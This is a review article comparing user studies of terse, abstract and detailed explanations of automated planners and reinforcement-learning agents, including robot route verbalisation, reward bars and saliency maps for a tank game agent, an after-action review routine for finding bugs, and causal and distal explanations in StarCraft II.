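# How the detail of plan explanations affects people's ability to predict and correct planners: evidence from user studies

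## What makes a plan explanation terse, abstract or detailed?

An automated planner is a computer system that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, such as which corridors a delivery robot should take or the order in which a factory should run its jobs. A plan explanation is an account of that sequence for the people who have to work with, approve or correct it. It can be a single sentence, or it can list every action and the conditions each one depends on. Researchers have run experiments with users to find out which serves people better, but the results need careful comparison because the meaning of "detail" varies between experiments.

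*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that takes an agent from its current state to its goal. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might be in. An agent with a policy may have only a next action to report, not a list of steps. "Planner" here covers both kinds of system, including robots and language-model agents that choose their actions one at a time.

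Chakraborti and colleagues treat an explanation as the answer to "why this plan?" or "why not that other plan?" The explanation succeeds if the person can then check that the plan has the claimed property, such as a lower cost than the alternative they had in mind.

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works. Someone who believes that a computer keeps a document only after they press "save" will correctly predict that switching it off first loses the work. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that people mostly want explanations when a system's behaviour departs from their mental model. Model reconciliation methods build explanations from the differences between the person's model and the planner's. Researchers have to infer the person's model from what they say and do. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI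 Systems* (2019) reported that few studies had examined mental models directly.

### Four kinds of detail

One explanation may be longer than another because it describes more steps, describes the same steps in finer detail, gives reasons, or covers parts of the system that the shorter one leaves out.

The number of steps in an explanation and its level of abstraction are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, varied them separately for a mobile robot that escorts visitors and carries objects between offices. Their "specificity" setting controls how much of the route the robot mentions. The robot gives the start, finish and total distance or time at the lowest value, the same information for each floor at the middle value, and a description of every stretch of the route at the highest. Their "abstraction" setting controls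 the vocabulary, which ranges from map coordinates to angles and metres, then left and right turns, then landmarks such as kitchens and room numbers. Because the settings are independent, the robot can describe a whole trip with two pairs of coordinates, which takes few steps and no abstraction, or narrate it corridor by corridor and name every place, which takes many steps and a high level of abstraction.

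Abstraction can also apply to the model of the task, as well as to the vocabulary. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) represent a less expert user's understanding of a task as a simplified version of the planner's model, then search for the smallest explanation that is sufficient for that user.

*PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) extends the robot-route scheme to task plans in general and adds a separate setting for how many justifications the text includes. At the lowest of its five levels, the text lists actions in order. Higher levels link an action to the one it makes possible next, then to later actions, then to the goals it achieves. In one example sentence, a robot locates a manager, "which will allow" a second robot to hand over some post later.

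Canal and colleagues also showed 42 respondents two of these texts, both describing the same office plan for two robots, and asked why particular actions were in the plan. One text was a step-by-step narrative without reasons, and the other was a compressed summary with reasons. More than 80% answered correctly with the summary, against about half with the step-by-step text. For each question, between 20% and 40% of respondents said they did not know the answer with the step-by-step text, against at most 2.38% with the summary. But the texts differed in both compression and reasons, so these results do not separate the two effects, and the questions were about reasons, which only the summary stated. The survey is decent evidence that people use reasons when they have them, but not that summaries work better than step-by-step plans.

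### Soundness, completeness and the worry about overload

The fourth kind of detail is completeness. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) pairs it with soundness, borrowing both terms from formal logic. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each part of an explanation describes the underlying system truthfully. Completeness ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation describes all of the system. A summary that omits half the steps is therefore incomplete, but it may still be sound. If an explanation gives a false reason, that reason is unsound even when the rest is accurate.

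Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati add a practical test of soundness. If the stated reason stops being true, the decision should change. For example, if a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan for lack of collateral, and the applicant then provides collateral, they can fairly expect a different answer.

One objection to complete explanations is that people will not read them or will be overwhelmed by them. This worry predates the 2013 study, in which Kulesza and colleagues cite a 2000 evaluation of 21 ways to explain recommendations. Its designers kept every version simple for fear of information overload. Research before 2013 had mostly compared simple explanations with none, leaving open the effects of fuller explanations.

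Their own experiment used a music recommender. The system found listeners with tastes like the participant's and selected artists from among theirs. It then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each of which voted on whether the participant would like a song. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and received paper sheets explaining the choices. After each song, a researcher asked why the system had picked it.

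Each of four groups received a different sheet. To vary soundness, the researchers explained the song choice with the real set of trees, a single tree that approximated it, or a crude rule based on one feature, such as loudness. To vary completeness, they showed 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners and included or left out the system's confidence and an overview of the whole process. One group had high soundness and high completeness, one had medium levels of both, and the other two were each high on one and low on the other.

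Participants who received the fullest explanations had three of the four highest mental model scores, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had instead expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. They calculated each score by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The two groups that received highly complete explanations also found them more worth the effort than the other groups did. The one-feature rule damaged trust. The group that received it gave the three lowest trust ratings, and one participant could not understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness.

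Some overload remained. People who received the full account of the trees voiced more than twice as many questions and doubts as the others (7.0 against 3.3 per person), and they looked at the overview about half as often as people with the one-feature rule. Explanations with high soundness but low completeness produced some of the worst mental models in the study. The kind of information added also mattered a good deal. Only two participants mentioned the confidence figures. People seldom consulted the abstract overview, but half of those who did then described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet.

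The study had only four or five people per group, and the researchers present it as qualitative. A song recommendation is also a single decision, with no sequence of actions to follow, and nobody had to predict what the system would recommend next. The study gives a reason to doubt that shorter explanations are automatically better, and it supplies two useful terms, but it doesn't settle how much of a plan to show. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) later used the findings to advise designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming users. The last goal conflicts with the first two, to a degree that has to be measured.

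### A delivery robot with a faulty plan

An invented example shows how an explanation can have one kind of detail without another. A robot with one gripper must take a parcel from the mail room to Room 12, in the laboratory wing. The short route from the lobby is the east corridor, where someone has left a ladder. The planner sends the robot down the west corridor, which ends at a closed fire door, so one of the plan's eight actions will fail.

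The explanation in one line is: "The robot will take the parcel to Room 12 by the west corridor."

In three abstract steps it becomes:

1. Collect the parcel from the mail room.
2. Go round by the west corridor, because a ladder blocks the east corridor.
3. Deliver the parcel to Room 12.

With all eight actions and their conditions it looks like this:

| | Action | What must already be true | What changes |
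|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up the parcel | Robot and parcel in mail room; gripper empty | Gripper holds parcel and is no longer empty |
| 2 | Drive to the lobby | Robot in mail room; way clear | Robot in lobby |
| 3 | Drive into the west corridor | Robot in lobby; west corridor clear | Robot in west corridor |
| 4 | Drive up to the fire door | Robot in west corridor; way clear | Robot at door |
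| 5 | Open the door | Robot at door; gripper empty | Door open |
| 6 | Drive into the laboratory wing | Robot at door; door open | Robot in laboratory wing |
| 7 | Drive to Room 12 | Robot in laboratory wing; way clear | Robot in Room 12 |
| 8 | Put down the parcel | Robot in Room 12; gripper holds parcel | Parcel in Room 12; gripper empty |

The robot has just stopped at the fire door, and a bystander wants to predict what it will do next. Only the table contains the answer, because neither shorter version mentions a door. If the robot had been in the lobby, the single sentence would have been enough.

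The three-step version explains the detour, but the table does not, despite its length. The table gives the conditions only for actions in the plan. The planner chose the detour because a condition failed for an action that the plan leaves out, driving down the east corridor. A designer could add this reason to the table or the one-line version in seven words.

The faulty step is action 5. Opening the door requires an empty gripper, and the robot has been holding the parcel since action 1. The standard notation, which Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati set out, makes the check mechanical. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions, pre(*a*), a set of facts it makes true, adds(*a*), and a set it makes false, dels(*a*). The robot can carry out *a* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and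 the new state is then

*s*′ = (*s* \ dels(*a*)) ∪ adds(*a*).

Picking up the parcel removes "gripper empty" from the state, and actions 2 to 4 do not restore it. The plan is invalid because the preconditions of action 5 are no longer a subset of the state. Adding two actions repairs the plan, so that the robot puts the parcel down before it opens the door and picks it up again afterwards.

A reader can find this fault only by seeing the conditions. Without the two right-hand columns, eight plausible actions remain, and the reader can still predict each one but has little reason to object to any. Reasons of the kind in *PlanVerb* would not help much either. "The robot will open the door, which will allow it to drive into the laboratory wing" correctly describes the action's purpose, but the fault is in what the action requires. Canal and colleagues suggest adding preconditions and effects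 to their texts in the future.

All three explanations are sound because they describe the plan truthfully, although the plan is wrong. A planner that tested every condition against its own model would not have produced this plan unless the model lacked the rule about the gripper. The table would then lack the rule too, and only a reader who knew the robot had one gripper would see the problem. More detail helps when it includes the fact needed to answer the question, and each answer here depends on a different fact.

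User studies of plan explanations measure five main outcomes:

- Prediction is whether a person can say what the planner will do next.
- Error finding is whether a person can tell a faulty plan or step from a sound one.
- Repair is whether a person can change the plan, or instruct the planner, so that the goal is reached.
- Trust is warranted when a person relies on the planner where it is right and refuses where it is wrong.
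- Workload is the time and mental effort that all this takes.

People who score well on one measure don't necessarily score well on another. For example, the bystander at the fire door who reads the table and answers "it will open the door" has correctly predicted the planner's next action but may have missed the error.

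## Does adding explanations help people predict a game-playing agent?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked people both to describe an agent that made a series of moves in a strategy game and to predict its moves, whereas the music recommender study asked only for descriptions. People saw two kinds of explanation, one kind, or none. Those who saw both kinds described the agent better than those who saw none. But explanations did not generally help people predict its moves, and at some points those who saw both kinds predicted worst.

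### Fourteen moves by a tank

The researchers built their own game so that every participant would consider the same decisions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and must attack an object, such as a fort or a town, in one of them. It gains points when enemy objects lose health or are destroyed, and loses points when the same happens to friendly objects or to the tank. After destroying an object, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health.

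The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 78% of participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. After a 20-minute tutorial, they worked through 14 decisions. At each one they saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. They then saw the agent's move and any explanation their group received. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

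People saw each explanation after they had made their prediction, so it could help only with later moves, by teaching them something general about the agent. The group without explanations could also learn, since it watched the same moves and saw how they changed the score.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

The agent had learned its policy by reinforcement learning, playing 30,000 practice games and adjusting its estimates of which moves lead to points. For a state *s* and an action *a*, it computes a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the points that will follow from taking *a* in *s*, with later points counting for less. It then takes the action with the highest value.

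A single value gives no reason for the choice. The researchers therefore had the agent learn a separate value for each of six types of reward, *c*, and add them up:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ*c* *Q**c*(*s*, *a*).

Take an invented map with two enemy forts, a friendly fort and a friendly town. The agent's values for attacking each enemy fort might be:

| Reward type | Attack the big enemy fort | Attack the small enemy fort |
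|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | +70 | +40 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | +90 | +100 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −20 | −30 |
| Friendly fort destroyed | −10 | −30 |
| Town or city damaged | −5 | −5 |
| Town or city destroyed | 0 | −10 |
| **Total** | **+125** | **+65** |

The agent attacks the big fort because that action has a value of 125, compared with 65 for the alternative. Reward bars show each action's six component values in a bar chart, so a viewer can see where the 60-point difference comes from. Of those 60 points, 20 come from enemy forts and 40 from smaller expected losses on the agent's own side.

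Saliency maps show which objects on the game map have most influence on a value. To make one, the researchers changed one property of one object, ran the altered map through the agent's neural networks, and measured how far the value moved:

Δ*u* = |*Q**c*(*s*′*u*, *a*) − *Q**c*(*s*, *a*)|,

where *s*′*u* is the game state with object *u* altered. If cutting a fort's health by 30% changes a value from 90 to 60, that fort scores 30 on the health map. The researchers made separate maps for five properties. They raised and lowered an object's health by 30% and kept the larger change, removed tanks, switched friends with enemies, switched large objects with small ones, and switched cities with forts. They then scaled the scores by the largest seen in 16,855 games and coloured them from black for no influence to white for the most.

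The researchers took both explanations directly from the agent's computations, without simplification, so that they would be sound. They also represented every input and output so that the explanations would be complete.

### Better descriptions of the agent

At the end of the session, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these answers out of 100, with 25 points for each of four main ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies over friends, and prefers large and healthy targets. They added small bonuses for subtler ideas and deducted points for mistakes.

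The group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = .005). People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, also scored significantly higher than people who did not (p = .0123). People who saw maps, with or without bars, scored higher than people who did not, but the difference missed the usual threshold of .05 (p = .0858). Neither the group with only bars nor the group with only maps scored significantly higher than the group with no explanation. This does not establish that people need both, because with only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit from the bars alone.

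Part of the gain may also have come from people repeating what they had been shown. The tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and one of the four main ideas was that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version, compares the descriptions with people's backgrounds. Without explanations, people with gaming experience tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44). The correlation was close to zero with reward bars alone and slightly negative with both explanations. The bars may have given non-gamers knowledge that gamers already had, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

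### Predictions depended on the situation

Accuracy ranged from nearly 100% at one decision point to below chance at others, and no group improved during the session. Each of the four groups was the most accurate at several points. Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging over all 14 decision points would hide these differences, so they looked for patterns in particular situations.

| Decision points | Situation | Result |
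|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | The agent's move was easy to guess | At least 75% correct without explanations |
| 6, 9, 11 | Simple reasoning was often enough | Most accurate with no explanation, least accurate with both |
| 10, 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | No group did better than chance; the group with both explanations came closest |
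| 3, 4, 7 | An enemy tank was on the map | More accurate with reward bars than without |

The results at points 6, 9 and 11 are the best evidence in the experiment that more information can make predictions worse, but they are not conclusive. If the four groups had finished in random order every time, the same group would still have come first and the same other group last at about one of the 14 points. This happened at three points, which is more than expected but could still be luck.

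Participants' written reasons suggest how extra information might lead to wrong predictions. At point 6, one participant with both explanations tried to combine the tank's own health, whether each object was friendly, and a tendency to attack enemies with more health, and chose the wrong target. A participant without explanations chose the right target because it had the lowest health of the enemies. The agent generally prefers healthy targets, so the participant who predicted wrongly had the better general description of it. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the agent.

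The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. Most people expected it to attack an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly town, and 77% predicted wrongly at point 4. None of the six reward types covers damage to tanks, which fits the agent's behaviour, and someone who had studied the bars could notice that points came from forts. Knowing this helped on three of the 14 maps.

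People who had seen explanations did not often use them to predict new moves, citing an earlier one only 1.0 to 1.4 times on average over the 14 decisions. Some people predicted what the next explanation would look like and worked backwards to the action. The groups with reward bars did this about three times as often as the group with saliency maps alone (3.5 and 3.3 times per person, against 1.0). But the group with only reward bars referred less than any other group to the current map, which was often the important information. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent's actions.

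Other explanations might still help people predict the agent, and a different scoring method might show a benefit in this experiment. Researchers have since re-scored the same predictions, and a StarCraft II study found that people predicted better when given causal explanations.

### The cost of seeing everything

Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 minutes for each of the others. The group given both explanations, bars and maps, hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. It also took longer at every decision than the researchers expected from adding together the extra time for each explanation.

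The journal version acknowledges that the two groups in this comparison had different numbers of saliency maps. The group with only maps saw one row of them, for the action the agent took, while the group with both explanations could look at four rows. The delay may therefore come partly from the number of maps. The same difference weakens any claim that combining bars and maps caused the poor predictions.

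Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, reported moderately more mental demand than people who saw only maps (p = .007). The bars also produced the clearest gains in description, so those gains seem to have required more mental effort.

### A flaw that eight people noticed

The agent had a flaw that the researchers call "paranoia". Its values for attacking enemies often included large expected losses from damage to friendly forts, even though it seemed never to attack its own side unless it had no alternative. The invented table above shows the same pattern, with negative values for friendly forts even though both actions attack an enemy.

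The flaw came from SARSA, the method that trained the agent. After each move, SARSA adjusts the value for each reward type:

*Q**c*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q**c*(*s*, *a*) + α [*R**c*(*s*, *a*) + γ *Q**c*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *R**c* is the reward the agent has just received, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action. The learning rate α (0.1) sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount factor γ (0.9) makes later points count for less.

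During training the agent sometimes attacked at random to explore, so *a*′ could be one of these attacks. Suppose that a random attack on the next map has a 50% chance of damaging a friendly fort, which loses 100 points. If the agent attacks at random one time in ten, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 points, or 4.5 after discounting. Repeated updates build this loss into the value of the current action. The random attacks stop when training ends, but the values still include the loss. A tank that survives longer will face more maps, so these mistaken losses add up and make survival look less valuable than it is.

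Only 8 of the 124 participants described this flaw, and all 8 had seen reward bars. The more detailed explanation has an advantage here, because a total value does not show which losses the agent expects and so would have hidden the flaw. But about half of the participants saw the bars, and roughly seven in eight of them did not mention the flaw.

### Giving people a routine for finding faults

In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues from the same research group later tested, in turn, two ideas about why people made so little use of explanations. One idea was that people struggle to form a coherent picture of an agent that has no model of its own world. The tank agent could estimate the value of an attack but did not predict what the map would look like afterwards.

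*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 22 people watched an agent play a two-player game in StarCraft II. The agent predicts the results of possible actions and arranges them in a search tree. Half the people saw this tree, and the other half saw only the information that an agent without such predictions would have. Both groups watched the same agent, so its behaviour did not differ between them. People who saw the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, against 20 in the other group. They used the explanation more, but the tree also gave them more to talk about, and the count is little evidence that they understood the agent better.

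The other idea was that people need a method for working through an explanation. The researchers adapted the After-Action Review, a debriefing routine the US Army devised in the 1970s. In their version, a facilitator sets out the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision, the person assessing the agent says what should happen, what did happen, why, and what they would change. The assessor ends by drawing lessons from all the decisions. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) tried the routine in a qualitative study and reported both strengths and weaknesses.

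Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment (*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, 2022) with 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken an AI class. They assigned 33 to the routine and 32 to a comparison group by flipping a coin. Both groups saw the same explanations, which were parts of the StarCraft II agent's search tree with bars showing its estimated chances of winning. The tree covered five of the 20 actions the agent had searched, including the two it rated best and the two it rated worst.

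The explanations contained ten known bugs, five at each of two decision points. Half were impossible predictions about the game, such as a single building producing two units in a round when it could produce only one. The others were wrong estimates of the outcome, such as a 99% chance of winning for one action and a 0.1% chance for a nearly identical one. The bugs had arisen naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in earlier trials could rarely find the subtle ones.

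People following the routine had to write what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They had to finish checking one row of the tree before moving to another, and they could label the problems they found. The comparison group wrote only what the agent had done and could search the tree in any order. The researchers gave credit for marking where a bug was and for describing it. Recall is the share of the ten bugs that a person found, and precision is the share of a person's reports that matched a known bug.

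| Average per person | With the routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all bugs | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Recall, impossible predictions | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Recall, wrong outcome estimates | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| Precision, all bugs | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The difference in recall is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p < .0001). The evidence for a difference in precision is weaker (p = .046), and the difference was not significant for either type of bug separately. Still, reporting more problems at random would not usually make people more precise. More people found each of the ten bugs with the routine than without it. Based on the recall scores, people using the routine were about three times as likely to find a given bug. Khanna and colleagues say almost six times as likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

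Even with the routine, people missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, and most of their reports did not match any of the ten on the list. The researchers had deliberately not defined "problem", so some of the unmatched reports may have described real weaknesses.

It is also unclear which part of the routine helped, because participants received the extra questions, the row-by-row search and the labels together, and they spent significantly more time on both decisions. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but about a fifth of participants did not complete that questionnaire. In a fair test of the questions themselves, both groups would use the same row-by-row search and spend the same amount of time.

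Both groups had the same detail, but one found about three times as many bugs. When short and detailed explanations are compared, a poor result with the detailed one may therefore reflect how people read it as well as what it contains. Everyone in the experiment had an explanation, so it does not show how many bugs people would find without one. The researchers had participants predict the agent's moves to get them thinking, but did not compare the groups' accuracy.

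## Do detailed causal explanations beat abstract ones?

The StarCraft II bug-finding experiment gave everyone the same explanations, so it could not show whether more detail helps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) compared an abstract and a detailed version of one explanation, for a different agent playing the same game. People who saw the abstract version predicted slightly more of the agent's moves, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also tested only one kind of detail, the small actions that make up a larger action.

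### From an action to a goal

The agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train soldiers and attack. It needed supply depots and barracks to train soldiers, and earned rewards for destroying enemy units and buildings.

The explanations came from an action influence model, which is a graph of what each action changes. The graph has nine variables, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and soldiers. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second when the agent takes a particular action. Each arrow's effect has a size as well as a direction, which the model represents with equations such as

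number of soldiers = *F*(supply depots, barracks), when the agent trains soldiers.

A variable has a separate equation for each action that can change it. The researchers drew the arrows themselves, then used regression to estimate the equations from the agent's play during training.

To answer a "why" question, the method finds the variable that the action changes directly and follows the arrows to the reward. The chain for building a supply depot runs from supply depots to soldiers to destroyed units and buildings. Madumal and colleagues worried that long chains would overwhelm people, so they kept only the first variable, the immediate causes of the reward, and the reward itself. The chains in this game are too short for this rule to remove anything.

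"Why not" questions need a comparison. Suppose that the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and a viewer asks, "Why not build barracks?" The method has four steps:

1. Trace the chain for the action the agent took: supply depots, soldiers, destroyed units and buildings.
2. Trace the chain for the alternative: barracks, soldiers, destroyed units and buildings.
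3. Use the equations to estimate the state in which building barracks would have been the better choice. Here it is the same as the actual state, except that there are three supply depots instead of one.
4. Keep only what differs between the two states, and add the goal.

The viewer then reads that building a supply depot is more desirable because it provides more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. A picture of the relevant part of the graph appears with the text.

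The equations describe how the game responds to actions, not how the agent chooses them, so an explanation can show why an action is a good idea without showing why the agent took it. Still, a program that used the linear equations to predict the agent's next action was right 94.7% of the time, so the full model contained most of the information needed for prediction. People saw only parts of that model.

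### What the detailed version added

The detailed version used the same kind of graph but split each action into smaller ones. "Build barracks" became selecting a worker, the type of building and a position for it. The paper mentions no extra reasons or conditions. A similar change to the delivery robot's plan would replace "open the door" with reaching for the handle, turning it and pushing.

One comparison group watched the game without explanations. The other saw a diagram with "relevant variable" explanations, an older method that identifies which variable an action is likely to increase.

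The researchers recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and put 30 in each group. Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions, and only those who could identify them continued. They then watched five 15-second clips and could ask unlimited "why" and "why not" questions about each.

The prediction test used eight new clips. After each one, participants chose the agent's next action from three descriptions or answered "I don't know". Four clips showed behaviour that a chain from the earlier clips could explain, with different numbers. The other four showed new behaviour that people could work out by combining chains. The text of the explanations stayed visible during the test, according to an earlier version of the same paper (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019). In the tank experiment, by contrast,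 people saw each explanation only after making their prediction.

A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none, for a maximum of 16. Guessing at random among the three actions would earn 5.3 points on average, and always answering "I don't know" would earn 8.

| What the group saw | Mean score | Mean score with no points for "I don't know" |
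|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal explanations | 10.90 | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 | 10.10 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 8.93 |
| No explanations | 8.53 | 8.47 |

The group without explanations scored little more than it would have by answering "I don't know" every time. But removing the points for that answer hardly changed any of the means, so people must rarely have chosen it. On average, people made about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 with abstract explanations, 5.1 with detailed ones and 4.2 with none (half the scores in the last column).

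### Which differences were significant?

The four groups differed significantly overall (p = .003). The researchers then compared every pair of groups, using a method that allows for the number of comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract and none | 2.400 | 0.534 to 4.265 | .006 |
| Abstract and relevant variables | 1.966 | 0.101 to 3.832 | .034 |
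| Detailed and none | 1.666 | −0.198 to 3.532 | .097 |
| Detailed and relevant variables | 1.233 | −0.632 to 3.098 | .316 |
| Abstract and detailed | 0.733 | −1.132 to 2.598 | .735 |
| Relevant variables and none | 0.433 | −1.432 to 2.298 | .930 |

The paper's text swaps the first two p-values. The table must be right, because the intervals are equally wide, so the larger difference should have the smaller p-value. The table also gives a difference of 0.733 between the abstract and detailed groups, but the printed means differ by 0.70. A mean of 10.93 for the abstract group would explain the discrepancy.

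A direct comparison found no significant difference between the abstract and detailed explanations, so the results do not show that the abstract version is better, even though only it significantly beat the two baselines. The detailed group's advantage over no explanation was about two-thirds as large as the abstract group's and narrowly missed significance.

The result does not show that the two versions are equally good, either. The interval for the difference runs from −1.132 to 2.598. The data are therefore compatible with the detailed version being better by about one point, or roughly half a correct prediction out of eight. They are also compatible with the abstract version being better by 2.6 points, which is more than its measured advantage over no explanation.

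To show that the versions are practically equal, researchers would first have to decide how large a difference would matter. If they chose one point, the whole interval would have to lie between −1 and 1. This interval is almost four points wide and extends past both limits. Adjusting for six comparisons widened it, but the unadjusted interval for a single comparison, estimated from that width, would be about −0.7 to 2.1, which still includes zero.

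Madumal and colleagues hypothesized that the group given the abstract version would score at least as high as the group given the detailed one, and they report rejecting this hypothesis. Rejecting it would require evidence that the detailed version was better, but the detailed group scored lower. The result supports only the weaker claim that they found no significant advantage for the abstract version.

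### Why the kind of detail matters

Participants probably did not need the extra information in the detailed version to answer the test questions. All four groups answered the same questions, and only one group had seen the smaller actions, so the answers presumably described actions such as "build barracks". Knowing that the agent selects a worker before it selects a position does not help someone predict whether it will build barracks or attack. People who saw the detailed version might have done better on a test about where the barracks would go.

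The experiment is therefore closer to a test of whether unnecessary detail does harm. It found no clear harm but could have missed a moderate amount. The paper reports no measure of workload, and its table of satisfaction ratings compares the abstract version only with the two baselines. People may have found the detailed version more tiring to read and still predicted almost as well.

The comparison with relevant variables explanations involves a more useful kind of detail. Those explanations connect an action to a variable it is likely to increase. The abstract causal explanation adds more causal information by continuing to the goal, and it can also answer "why not" questions. People who saw it predicted significantly better. The two explanations differ in several ways, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the link to the goal produced the gain. But the result suggests that an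 explanation can be abstract about actions and still benefit from giving more reasons.

In the abstract group, participants who asked more questions did not score significantly higher (p = .33). This is weak evidence about the value of seeing more explanations, because participants chose their own questions and those who were already confused may have asked more.

Participants also rated their confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed, but none of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction to develop, or that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If the agent wasn't trustworthy, higher trust would have been a bad result.

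### Telling people what an action makes possible

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same researchers tried adding information about the agent's future actions to its explanations. They define a distal action as the later action that depends most on the current one. For example, the agent cannot train marines, the game's basic soldiers, until it has built barracks, so training marines may be the distal action for building barracks. The idea came partly from 240 explanations of the agent written by 30 people, who often mentioned what it would do later.

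The new method has three parts. A small decision tree imitates the agent's policy and supplies the conditions that led to an action. The causal graph removes causally irrelevant conditions and supplies the goal. A neural network trained on earlier sequences of play predicts the distal action.

In the paper's example, the agent trains a marine when a viewer expected it to build barracks. The ordinary causal explanation is that training a marine provides more units, which helps destroy the enemy's units and buildings. The distal explanation adds that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units and that training another will enable it to attack. Knowing the optimal number of units and the later attack could both help the viewer predict the agent's actions.

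The study had 90 participants, again from Mechanical Turk. Each person went through three scenarios built with StarCraft II: a battle, a rescue and a joint construction task. They had no explanations in one scenario, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the third. Which explanation went with which scenario varied between people. Each combination had 30 people, who answered four questions each.

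| Correct answers | No explanations | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Joint construction | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper also prints 50% for causal explanations in the battle, but its test statistics fit 53%.)

Distal explanations were significantly better than none in all three scenarios. They were significantly better than causal explanations only in joint construction, where the difference was 31 percentage points (p < .001). The differences in the battle (7 points, p = .297) and the rescue (9 points, p = .095) were not significant.

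These p-values come from a test that treats all 120 answers in a cell as independent, although each person supplied four of them. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The paper's *t*-tests also found a clear advantage for distal explanations in joint construction. But ordinary causal explanations beat no explanation significantly in only one scenario, the battle, and that result was borderline in the *t*-tests (p = .056).

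In the joint construction task, the agent and the participant each controlled half of the map and had to build a series of structures together. Participants chose what they would do to help the agent, rather than predicting its next action. An explanation that names the action the agent is working towards is especially useful for that choice, which may be why the gain was so large.

This experiment had no group that saw the smaller actions from the earlier study, so it does not settle whether the abstract or the detailed version is better. Distal explanations also differ from causal ones by adding a future action and a target quantity and by drawing their conditions from a different model. The experiment does show that adding information can greatly improve results when it fits the task. With 30 people in each cell, the experiment could detect a difference of 31 points but could easily miss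 one of 7 or 9.

### Eight experts and a graph of the battlefield

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, argue that action influence models do not suit games in which many units act at once, because a graph in which every arrow belongs to an action mostly repeats what the units can do, for example, that attacking units destroy bases. In their own graphs, each variable is the number of units of one type on one side. For every pair of variables, a statistical model estimates how a change in one would affect the other if the rest stayed the same. An arrow appears only if at least 95% of the estimates suggest an effect in one direction.

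The researchers used two levels of explanation for MicroRTS, a small strategy game made for research. A global graph summarises the relationships over many games, and a local model gives the strength of each relationship at the current moment as a number. In one local model, friendly barracks increase the number of ranged units, which attack from a distance, and each extra friendly ranged unit reduces the number of enemy heavy units. A reader can infer that the agent should build barracks and then ranged units.

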